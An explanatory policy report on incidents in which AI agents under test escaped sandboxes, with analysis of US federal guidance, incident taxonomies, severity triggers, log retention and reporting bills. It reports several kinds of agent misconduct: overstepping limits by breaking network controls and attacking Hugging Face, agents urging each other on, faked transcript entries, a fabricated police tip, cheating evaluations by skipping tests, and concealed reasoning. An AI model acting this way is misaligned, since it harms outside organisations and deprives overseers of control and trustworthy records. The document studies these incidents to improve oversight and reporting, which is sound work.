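The attack on Hugging Face easily meets most parts of the definition. OpenAI's agents got past explicit network controls and broke into another company, although their instructions limited each of them to one specified flaw. But the agents also instructed each other, as when one posted "GO" after another hesitated. If a fellow agent counted as an adversarial source, much of the attack would be "instructed" and fall outside the category. That reading seems wrong, because the definition refers to "one or more" agents and can treat a group as a single source. The answer is less clear if the instructions come from another developer's agent, which might well be adversarial.

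The definition would have applied before the agents reached Hugging Face, because it does not require an outside victim. When the agents took administrator control of OpenAI's package service on 26 June, they compromised one of its security measures. Their message-sharing in May might also qualify, since OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. OpenAI could reply that notes between agents working on spreadsheet tasks were not significant.

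In Irregular's tests, the agents found the internet connection already open. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that these cases and the Hugging Face attack are technically different failures and should not be treated as one. Both can still be control incidents, because an agent can break an implicit rule against attacking real companies without defeating a technical control.

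It is harder to say whether the attacks were uninstructed. Anthropic had told Claude Opus 4.7 to break into a fictional company, and the model attacked a real one whose website had the matching domain name. Anthropic could argue that the model followed its instructions and mistook the real company for the fictional one. That argument is reasonable for the model's first contact with the website, but not for what it did after recognising that the target was real. The definition doesn't specify how closely an action must match an instruction. It also leaves unclear who the operator was, since Anthropic wrote the prompts and Irregular built the environment.

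Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police involved no intrusion, but it fits the agencies' example of unauthorised communication with an outsider. Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms, so the limit it broke would have to be implicit. Such a limit is easy to accept, because no operator would think an agent needed to be told not to invent evidence about a murder.

The larger doubt is whether the action was significant, since the tip seems to have had little effect. But the definition applies "significant" to the agent's actions, and sending the police a false account of a murder is serious even if nobody acts on it. Under the NSA's looser description, the lack of any clear real-world impact might exclude the tip.

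### Near misses

A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The test is the risk of losing control, so it doesn't require judging how close the event came to causing harm. The June takeover of OpenAI's package service would be a near miss under a rule based on outside victims, but it is a control incident under the federal definition.

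One example of a control near miss would be discovering that a test machine had been mistakenly connected to the internet, before an agent used the connection. Another would be an agent's failed attempt to get past a working network control, if the attempt showed that a later one might succeed.

If the definition is read literally, thousands of uneventful runs could count as near misses. The agencies expect agents to exploit misconfigurations often, so an agent on a machine with an accidental internet connection always presents a foreseeable risk. Yet Anthropic's July search found intrusions in only six of some 141,000 runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

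Counting a faulty setup once and listing the runs it affected would be more useful, but it requires good records. SC Media's commentary recommends that customers ask an evaluator whether it could tell them which of their runs used a faulty configuration if it discovered the fault three months later.

### Who should receive a report

Most of the other practices concern containment. Operators should restrict what agents can reach, monitor them with tools the agents cannot alter, stop agents that stray, and verify the controls before restarting them. The last three cover reporting and, according to National Law Review and The Vanguard USA, work as follows.

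| Recipient | What the operator should share | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | Notice of the incident, then timelines and transcripts for their response teams | Voluntary, unless another law or a contract requires it |
| CISA and law enforcement | Whatever existing reporting law demands | Mandatory where such a law applies |
| CAISSI at NIST and the Super Intelligence Security Center at the NSA | Control incidents and near misses, including the unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them | Voluntary, after any mandatory report |
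| The public | Details of the incident, where appropriate and as early as feasible | Voluntary, unless another law requires publication |

The affected parties include those whose systems an agent used on the way to its final target. In July, that would have meant the Modal customer whose application the agents took over, as well as Hugging Face. The agencies also want developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers to share lessons with one another. Such sharing might have exposed the problem in Irregular's tests sooner, if one customer had noticed it and told the others.

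The agencies also recommend that operators set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. An administrator who found thousands of strange posts on a wiki would still have to work out whose agents had written them, but could ask operators through these channels.

The mandatory row of the table is nearly empty for a private developer because existing cyber law puts most of its duties on victims. Voluntary reporting to CISA takes little effort. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), organisations can use CISA's online form without signing in, and the agency's official estimate is that it takes 30 minutes to prepare and complete. Those who sign in can track the report and follow up with the agency.

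The agencies ask that reports to CAISSI and the NSA's centre explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as describe the systems it compromised. Victims can rarely supply such an explanation, which would be useful to anyone studying why agents stray from their tasks.

But this arrangement could also split reports of the same incident between offices. A victim would probably report the intrusion to CISA, while the developer would explain it to CAISSI and the NSA's centre. CISA can link attacks only through the reports it receives, so in a case like July's, the offices would have to share information or the developer would have to report to all three.

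Companies may also share less than the agencies want. National Law Review notes that the document does not address legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. It advises companies to put incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but such a company will be reluctant to give victims and the government its frank analysis of what went wrong. Timelines and transcripts may be easier to share, because they record events without assigning blame.

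### How much voluntary guidance can do

The guidance's weakness is that a company can ignore it without penalty. For example, the reporting practices would not have required Google to confirm Gemini's intrusions any sooner. The phrase "as early as feasible" also sets no deadline.

National Law Review replies that voluntary practices are likely to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It expects the new definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence parties demand in lawsuits. The article's main author, Frances Green, is not a detached observer, because she belongs to a task force of the NIST consortium that commented on the guidance. The prediction is still plausible, especially for contracts. For example, an evaluator and a developer could agree to tell each other about any control incident within a day, and that agreement would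 be binding even though the guidance is voluntary.

Lawsuits are a weaker incentive, because someone has to know about an incident before they can sue. If the victim hasn't noticed the incident, a standard of reasonable conduct has little effect until the developer chooses to disclose it to the victim.

### What victims get from it

Parnes objects that the agencies took the laboratories' point of view. None of the organisations he lists was training or evaluating an agent when the incident reached it, so none belonged to the document's main audience. He writes that they were all victims and "are not covered by the document".

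That is true of the intended readers but overstates the case for the contents, which include victims as people the operator should notify and help, and as possible users of the inbound reporting channel. Addressing the organisation that controls the agent is also reasonable, because only that organisation can shut the agent down or read its full transcripts. A company whose server an agent has entered can already use ordinary guidance on intrusions.

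Parnes makes a better point about evidence. The agencies recommend that operators monitor the model, its scaffolding, the host machine and the network. He adds that the organisation an agent acts on has its own records, such as those of logins, access permissions and tokens, which the agent did not write. These records would be valuable because some agents faked entries in their transcripts in July. The operator would need them too, since it can see which commands an agent sent but not always what those commands did.

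Those records can be deleted before a late notification arrives. Parnes says that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, and OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach only about a week before that limit. A slightly longer delay might have left Services Australia without the logs it needed to check OpenAI's account. Parnes also cites the roughly four months Google took to confirm its cases publicly, but Google may have told the affected companies earlier.

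He has a similar complaint about credentials. The agencies advise the operator to revoke those "under the organization's control", which leaves a victim to cancel its own. The operator usually can't cancel a victim's credentials, but it can say which ones the agent used, and prompt notice lets the victim cancel them while that still helps.

Much of Parnes's alternative is advice to potential victims. Parnes says they should make sure developers can find the right person to contact, require notification in contracts with suppliers of agents, and report any intrusion to CISA and the police. The slow handling of OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal supports the first recommendation. The contract terms would help only customers, and most known victims were not customers for the agent that entered their systems.

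### Finding the cause before naming the incident

Because the definition excludes prompt injection and backdoors, an operator can't be certain that a control incident occurred without knowing why the agent acted. An agent that starts scanning unfamiliar servers while browsing the web may have chosen to do so itself, or it may be following text on a page it read earlier. The first alert will often look the same in both cases.

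Complete logs might settle the question quickly, but only if no agent has tampered with them. According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend that humans verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check them using models from a different family than the one involved. METR's investigation of the July attack did not follow the second recommendation, since it relied partly on one of the models involved.

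This may become harder as tests grow. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone and encourage companies to bring in independent auditors. Some critics would prefer established incident-response firms to the small group of research organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly used. Such firms would have more experience of tracing outside attackers, but investigators also need to explain why a model did something nobody asked for, which is closer to METR's usual work.

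Under voluntary guidance, uncertainty about the cause does little harm. An operator can stop the agent and warn the victim without knowing whether an attacker was involved, and it can share its findings with CAISSI even if the event turns out to be a prompt injection. The uncertainty would be a serious problem if a legislature copied the definition into a reporting law, because a company could wait to report until it had ruled out an adversary. California's deception clause has the same flaw. A law could avoid it by making the agent's actions alone trigger the first report.

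The White House, which wants information sooner than the guidance requires, faces the same difficulty. Its task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents, though the demand does not in itself create a legal duty, and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. That process cannot produce immediate reports if it requires proof that the agent's actions were uninstructed, because companies rarely have that proof on the first day.

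### The revision of NIST's general guidance

NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. According to Nelson's slides, the guidance is for incident response teams in every organisation, so a revision could reach the victims Parnes considers neglected as well as the developers who run the agents.

The plan appears in NIST IR 8621, an internal report that NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced on 2 November. The report summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report and the October guidance both respond to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the Action Plan called on NIST to include AI incidents in existing response doctrine and practice.

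NIST is considering dividing SP 800-61 into two parts, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The plan also includes separate voluntary principles for highly capable agents that go beyond their task in training and evaluation. These principles appear to be the October guidance.

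The proposed division resembles the one between target and source, but Part B would cover misuse, in which a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, as well as actions that no one instructed. An agent that a criminal directs to attack a company would come under the same part as an agent that attacks it during a test, although only the second causes a control incident. Grouping them would suit victims, who usually can't tell them apart, but developers need the distinction because the remedies differ.

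Part B refers to actions that "may cause harm", whereas the working definition at the May workshop required harm. If NIST keeps the new wording, an agent that leaves its sandbox and damages nothing would no longer fall outside both groups.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants also wanted common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents. They discussed stronger contract terms on notification. Another concern was that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. One answer is to repeat the test many times from the same point, as Anthropic did in its reruns, and report how often the model attacks. A standard form could include that rate along with the original transcript.

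NIST has not committed to publishing Part B. If it publishes only Part A, security teams will have new guidance on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and laboratories will have the October practices for their tests. A company whose agent sends a false report to the police during ordinary work will still have only a document that "may also apply" to it.

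## Incident databases and taxonomies for AI agents

Several public databases already classify AI incidents, and researchers have recently proposed schemes for agents specifically. The attack on Hugging Face would fit into most of them, but under different headings, because some sort incidents by cause, some by harm and others by technique. It might appear as property damage in one and as unexpected code execution in another.

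### The AI Incident Database and MIT's tracker

The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups public reports of AI failures into incident records so others can learn from them. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), the AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so near misses qualify if someone makes them public.

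AIID hosts several taxonomies because its developers expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Nobody has yet applied any of them to the whole database. One, Goals, Methods and Failures, classifies causes by recording the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure that led to the incident. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, point out that outsiders nearly always know a system's goal but seldom the exact cause of its failure. Annotators can therefore mark a cause as "known" or only "potential". The "potential" label would have suited the two companies' early explanation of the July attack, which METR later contradicted.

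Another AIID taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies harm. It separates tangible harm, such as financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur. An escape that damaged nothing could go under potential harm, but the entry wouldn't show how the agent got out.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker reclassifies AIID's records by harm and cause. It sorts harms into seven domains with 24 subdomains, and causes by which entity acted, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The entity can be an AI system, so an annotator can record directly that an agent was responsible. Intent and timing are harder to classify for a sandbox escape. OpenAI's agents meant to break into Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not intend them to, and the July test used both an unreleased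 prototype and a model already on sale.

Sidhu and colleagues think that several taxonomies can usefully coexist because each answers a different question. Conflicting definitions are a bigger problem because legal duties depend on them. A database could therefore start labelling sandbox escapes without much trouble, even while lawmakers disagree about which ones developers must report.

### How the OECD's monitor recorded the summer's incidents

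The OECD's AI incident monitor gathers news articles about AI failures and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident is an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, including harm to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so near misses are classed as hazards. Because the definition of an incident covers development, it avoids the EU's dispute about models that are still in testing.

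Two OECD entries cover the summer's escapes, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* and *Autonomous AI Escapes Sandbox and Launches Cyberattack, Prompting EU Regulatory Response*. The second seems to have come from an article about changes to the EU AI Act.

| | *AI Models Escape Sandboxes* | *Autonomous AI Escapes Sandbox* |
|---|---|---|
| Developers named | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, a Chinese company | None |
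| Victim | Hugging Face and "other public services" | "A real IT system" |
| Where the AI was | "Controlled testing environments" | "Regulatory sandbox" in the summary, "test environment" in the explanation |
| Types of harm | Economic or property, reputational, public interest | Economic or property |
| Affected groups | Businesses and the general public | Businesses |
| Classification | Incident | Incident |

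A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. No published account of the summer's attacks suggests that a regulator was supervising the tests. The entry's explanation refers to a test environment, so the software, or the article it was summarising, probably mixed up the two meanings of "sandbox". A reader who took the summary literally would think a European authority had let an AI system under its supervision attack someone.

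The other entry is more informative but misleading. It describes all the models as having escaped, although Anthropic's and Meta's had found the internet connection already open. It also treats unauthorised access and attempts to cause harm as enough to make these events incidents, even where no damage followed, although under the OECD's own definitions an attempt that harmed nobody is a hazard rather than an incident.

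The two entries also show why counting records would be an unwise way to count escapes. One combines cases from at least four developers, and the other probably describes one of the same attacks again. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, asking when a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The OECD warns users that information in the monitor does not represent its official views, and these errors, along with the wrong year in the German wiki entry, are reasons to heed that warning.

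Better reports could correct some of this. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria that governments could use for mandatory or voluntary reports, seven of which are compulsory. They include the date, the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, and the model and its task. The OECD also plans to let outsiders submit incidents to the monitor and add to existing entries, so a developer or victim could point out that a sandbox was not a regulatory one.

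To build the framework, Perset and colleagues started with 88 criteria from four existing sources, including AIID and a portal for product recalls. They kept those that appeared in at least three sources and added a few that supplied essential details. This selection method makes the framework easy to combine with existing systems, but it tends to exclude details that matter mainly for a new kind of incident. Perset and colleagues accept that governments may need further guidelines to get information on causes from "specific actors with privileged access", which for a sandbox escape would mean the developer or evaluator.

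### Cybersecurity vocabularies

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is a general scheme for describing security incidents consistently. It records the actor, the action, the asset affected and the attribute affected, such as confidentiality. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, each has a fixed list of values. Hugging Face could easily have described the July attack as hacking by an outsider. But OpenAI would have had the same trouble naming the actor in the takeover of its research cluster as with CISA's form. VERIS keeps its permitted values in a separate file from the main scheme, so if none fits an autonomous AI system, the maintainers could add one without redesigning the rest.

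The maintainers are also considering a way to record the order of events in a future version. That would help with cases like the one in July, when the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems before reaching an outside company.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of evidence for these techniques. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. If an agent used a technique against a real company during a test, the technique would be hard to grade, because the attack would be real but the agent is not a threat actor in the usual sense. MITRE also works on sharing reports of AI incidents, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, note that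 this work covers AI systems in general and does not address the specifics of agents.

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is a guide for security teams that defend AI systems. It sorts incidents into performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethics and bias problems, and misuse. An agent that attacks a third party without instructions does not fit any of these well. "Unexpected/Harmful Outputs" is too weak a description of a break-in, and "AI-Assisted Attacks" suggests that a person was using the AI. A second list sorts security incidents by attack vector and area of impact, but in its examples, such as poisoned training data and stolen models, the AI system is the target.

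### Schemes for agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR; Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has a class, "safety failure", for events that no adversary triggered. The registry contains 487 public records of incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations involving agents. It codes each record by whether the agent acted, the AI was the target, or a person acted on the AI's output. It also codes the agent's autonomy, its tools, how the event began, any guardrail and whether it held, and whether a real party suffered harm. A real party suffered harm in 87 of the 92 safety failures. AIR would presumably record the Hugging Face attack as a safety failure in which the agent acted and caused real harm.

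Kumar and colleagues also assign codes from a list of ten risks for agents by OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. Only the code for unexpected code execution mentions a "sandbox escape" in any of these schemes. It would fit OpenAI's agents in July, which got out by exploiting software flaws. A different code covers an agent that misuses a tool within its permissions, which seems closer to what happened in the UK institute's tests. A third covers the abuse of credentials. Separate codes help an engineer fix a particular weakness, but someone looking for every case in which an agent under test reached a third party's systems would have to search several of them.

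AIR's main weakness is the lack of public information. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how the guardrails performed, and the field for the agent's level of tool access is empty in every record. The results also depend on the mix of publishers. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded. Kumar and colleagues are right to warn against using such figures to estimate how often agents fail. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. One person made or settled all the initial labels, although a second reviewed every record.

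A database can record that an agent escaped, but investigators also need to know why. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors arise from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the agent's task, its tools and the information available to it. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. An incident can have causes in all three groups, as the cases in Irregular's tests may have had. The open connection and the fictional company's real domain name were contextual factors. What Anthropic called "biased reasoning" was a cognitive error, and training, a system factor, may have encouraged it. Ezell and colleagues define an incident by its harm, but their method also works for hazards.

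Pustozerova and colleagues consider agents that an attacker has compromised. They distinguish security, which protects an AI system from outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. This division is close to the federal one between target and source. Drawing on 23 experts, they propose recording what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated each task, and how agents communicated. They say the OpenAI and Anthropic cases fall outside their main subject but think their way of describing an agent could still be useful for those cases. It would suit the July attack in particular, because it separates the autonomy that designers intended from the autonomy the agent actually had.

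They also warn that if a published category is so narrow that it contains very few reports, readers may be able to identify who filed them. This would be a serious problem for anonymous statistics on sandbox escapes, because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

### Loss of control and severity

An escape can also count as a loss of control, but researchers disagree about what that term means. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. The report found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria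 for detection.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a stricter definition of loss of control, under which control must be impossible or extremely costly to regain. It considers only catastrophic scenarios and divides the recoverable ones into adversarial cases, in which the AI deliberately undermines control, and accidental cases, such as agents coordinating in ways nobody planned. The response depends on which of three severity classes an incident falls into, and ranges from isolating particular systems to shutting down power supplies.

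The July attack had features of both types, because the agents coordinated without a plan from OpenAI and deliberately got past its controls. But OpenAI eventually stopped them by shutting down its own workloads, so the attack probably doesn't meet Gruetzemacher's definition. His scheme covers only emergencies, so it leaves out near misses.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) has a much lower threshold. It defines an AI incident as a system unexpectedly departing from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeding the risk that society or an organisation tolerates, even if no harm results. The book is a guide to organising a response, so it offers no reporting form, but it classifies situations by whether an organisation can observe and control its AI. In July, this differed between the two organisations involved, as Hugging Face could see the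 damage but could not switch off the agents, while OpenAI could have switched them off but did not yet know that they were attacking Hugging Face.

### A stress test of severity triggers

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules for flagging serious incidents catch the right ones. They derived eight criteria from 27 candidate factors and arranged the criteria in a flowchart with three possible results. "Escalate" means that an incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary.

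The criteria were tested on ten incidents using the evidence available at different times, and details were then varied to see when the result would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. For example, a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent met the threshold for immediate escalation. An exposed database on a platform for agents led to an alert as a near miss. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not meet the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

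The five-level severity scale, on which Level 4 is "severe" and Level 5 is "catastrophic", caused problems. Two incidents, a wave of fake sexual images and psychological harm among chatbot users, each reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none. Both were still escalated because Gomez and colleagues also assessed the individual cases together as one larger incident. The result therefore depended partly on their judgement, which they admit may happen with this method.

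Gomez and colleagues identify four faults in existing rules:

- Most rules require confirmed harm, even for events that developers should report before harm occurs.
- They assess incidents one at a time and so miss harm that builds up.
- Some legal thresholds are too vague for a developer to apply, while others are precise but very high.
- They assume that an incident has a beginning and an end, which doesn't suit continuing harm to a large population.

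For the second fault, Gomez and colleagues point to EU rules for financial companies, which combine related incidents with the same root cause and set intermediate thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a cost above €100,000. For the first fault, they appear to quote California's whistleblower definition instead of its reporting definition, but their criticism applies to both.

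None of the ten incidents was an escape from a test, so the study doesn't directly show how its criteria would handle one. One criterion requires immediate escalation when a developer loses control, whether or not harm follows, and the July attack would probably meet it. The cases in Irregular's tests are less certain to meet it, because the developers could argue that they never lost control. But the criterion for incidents with a shared cause would group these cases, and the near-miss criterion might then produce an alert. The most similar of the ten incidents received only an alert. In that incident, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work, much as Mythos 5 put pressure on a maintainer on GitHub.

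The flowchart by Gomez and colleagues leaves out the AI's intent, its level of autonomy, the environment it ran in and how long the incident took to detect. This is reasonable for a quick decision, since an agent's intent may still be unknown on the first day. But without these factors, the flowchart would not distinguish an escape during a test from an attack by a public product.

### How the schemes compare, and what they leave out

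*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes seven features of reporting systems, including how far a risk must have materialised to be reportable. AI incident schemes differ considerably on this requirement.

| Scheme | Purpose | Classifies mainly by | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Learning from public failures | Cause or harm, depending on the taxonomy | Yes |
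| MIT's tracker | Reclassifying AIID's records | Cause and harm | Yes, where AIID has them |
| OECD's monitor and framework | Tracking and comparing incidents across countries | Harm | Yes, as hazards |
| MITRE's ATLAS | Cataloguing attacks on AI systems | Technique | Includes techniques that have caused no harm |
| CoSAI | Helping security teams respond | Mostly technique | No separate type |
| AIR | Comparing real failures with tests of agents | Technique, cause and harm | Yes, as events without real harm |
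| Ezell and colleagues | Finding causes | Cause | Yes, as hazards |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | Describing compromised agents | Cause and technique | Considered useful, without a separate category |
| Gruetzemacher | Emergency response | Cause and severity | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Preparing organisations to respond | Ability to observe and control | Yes, since no harm is necessary |
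| Gomez and colleagues | Deciding which incidents to escalate | Harm, severity and spread | Yes |

These differences would matter less if records could be translated from one scheme to another. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had left gaps and produced data that could not be compared, and it called for a standard classification of AI incidents. But a standard that merely combined the existing schemes would still omit several facts about sandbox escapes.

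None of the schemes appears to have a dedicated field for why an agent could reach outside systems. AIR comes closest, because it records whether an agent bypassed a guardrail. But an entry for "no guardrail" could describe either a connection Irregular left open by mistake or one the UK institute opened on purpose.

The schemes also seem to lack fields for the test itself. Annotators have no standard way to record whether the agent was in training, under evaluation or doing internal work, which safeguards the developer had reduced, or whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits. The schemes don't clearly separate the company that developed the model from the evaluator that built the environment, although each may hold different evidence.

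An annotator could put any of this in a written description, but other researchers could not easily search for or count it. The same is true of the date the operator warned the victim. Without that date, nobody could use these databases to measure delays like the one in the Medicare case.

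## What a report should contain, and proposals for new reporting duties

Most of the facts missing from these databases are in the records of whoever ran the test, so a reporting rule could require testers to disclose them. Shortly after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed the questions that its public summary left open. Some, which they credit to the AI researcher Stephen Casper, concern how alarming the event was. Others concern how well the company prepared and responded, and whether the systems are safe now. A regulator would want answers to nearly all of these questions, while victims and other developers need less information, but sooner.

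### What each party needs to know

A company whose systems an agent has entered needs to know whose agent it was, what it touched and whether it has stopped. The most useful details are the accounts and credentials the agent used, the times of its connections, and the name of someone to call. The company can act on these without knowing which model was involved. The developer should also say what it hasn't checked, because finding no sign of copying calls for a different response from not having looked.

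Attribution is the hardest of these for a victim to work out alone. Hugging Face's only clue was the name of an OpenAI server, and the researchers who studied the German wiki had to infer whose agents had posted there. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) discusses identifiers that services could use to decide which agents to admit. With such identifiers, the State Department might have known who was sending it visa applications. They would be less useful against an agent that has broken out and is using stolen credentials, since nothing forces such an agent to identify itself. The developer would then need its own record of the outside addresses its agents contacted, to compare with the victim's logs.

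Other developers need to know which safeguard failed, and whether they depend on the same software or supplier. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in a commercial product, and Irregular had run one faulty scenario for several customers. A warning about either could leave out the victim's name and the agent's transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement should cover flaws in sandbox software, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how members use it were unclear.

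Arnold and Llerena's remaining questions suit a regulator:

- How hard was the sandbox to escape, and had the company secured it adequately?
- What instructions and incentives did the agents have?
- How did the models and their safeguards differ from those on public release?
- How did the company detect the breach, and how long did detection and containment take?
- Had it seen similar incidents before?
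- When did it warn the affected parties and the police?
- How and when will it restart testing, and with what new safeguards?
- What does it still not know?

The answers affect how worried a regulator should be. If the prompt strongly pressured the agents to succeed at any cost, the behaviour may be rarer elsewhere. If the same model is on sale with only a filter added, the public is more exposed to the danger. A company has most reason to skip the question about earlier incidents, which was also the most revealing one in July, because OpenAI's staff had seen warnings since May.

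### The logs that answer these questions

A developer can answer questions about an incident only if it still has the evidence. GovAI recommends that rules specify what data developers must preserve, and research on agents gives a fairly detailed idea of which data to include.

The basic record is what Pustozerova and colleagues call the runtime trace, which includes message histories, execution logs and the systems the agent was connected to. They recommend describing an incident as a trajectory, meaning the steps that led to the harmful state, because the end state alone would not show how the agent got there. The developer has to record some of the evidence while the agent is running, because text that misled the agent may be in its working context only briefly.

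They also want developers to save the agent's reasoning text. As an example of its value, Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought plainly showed that it planned to cheat in an evaluation by skipping software tests. But they also cite a finding that models can learn to hide bad behaviour if developers penalise them for reasoning about it. Anyone who relies on an agent's reasoning in a report should therefore state whether the developer trained the model this way.

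When several agents take part, no single log is enough. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that combining logs can help explain how agents interact. An investigator who read only one agent's transcript from the July attack could have missed the message board used to coordinate it. The agents' stored memory also changes over time, and Pustozerova and colleagues want a tamper-resistant record of those changes. The whole trace should be tamper-resistant too, given the faked entries METR found.

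Pustozerova and colleagues mention a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which the 2026 cases suggest is too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and the State Department's batch of visa applications came to light about 13 months after the model reportedly sent them. An 18-month minimum would have covered both. Keeping logs that long is expensive, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider efficient collection and storage an open research problem. A rule could reduce the cost by requiring long retention only for runs in which an agent could reach outside systems, whether or not that access was intended.

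### GovAI's seven recommendations

Preserving data is one of seven changes that Zaheed Kara proposes in GovAI's policy brief of 18 September. The full list is:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents.
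5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Extending the rules to training and internal use would do the most to cover sandbox escapes, since it would settle the dispute over whether the EU's rules apply to a model under test. Independent investigation would address a different weakness, which GovAI notes is that EU rules don't require an outside investigation or the routine sharing of lessons. METR's inquiry provided some of this voluntarily, within limits OpenAI had agreed to.

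### Who should report, and for what purpose

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare reporting systems in nine US industries and identify seven choices that a designer must make: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how far the risk must have developed, whether reporting is mandatory, who may know the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next.

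They distinguish four stages in how far a risk has developed: hazard, situation, near miss and harm event. A test machine connected to the internet by mistake is a hazard, and running an agent on it creates a situation. If the agent then attacks a real company and fails, that is a near miss, and if it succeeds and does damage, that is a harm event. The federal guidance can already treat the discovery of the faulty machine as a near miss. A law could avoid too many reports by starting one step later, with what the agent did.

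The choice of goal affects most other choices in designing a reporting system. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. One solution is to run two systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another that lets the public prompt a regulator to investigate.

They also favour collecting reports from several kinds of source. In one study of aircraft striking wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Evaluators could play a similar role for AI. Irregular, for example, could have reported the test configuration while each developer reported its own model's behaviour. One office could take both kinds of report on different forms, as the US system for problems with medicines does.

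### Bills in Congress

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the federal bill that comes closest to covering sandbox escapes, predates the Hugging Face attack. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 25 June. GovInfo lists it as H.R. 9477, and LegiScan shows that it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. By late August, two Democrats had joined as cosponsors and no vote had been recorded, according to PolicyRisk. In mid-September, CNA reported that the US still did not generally require companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discovered it.

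The bill would require a developer to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a covered model has tried to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or obtain "unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". The attempt need not cause harm. Because the bill includes access to systems, it would cover both the break-ins in Irregular's tests and OpenAI's escape, whatever the state of the barrier. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models are covered.

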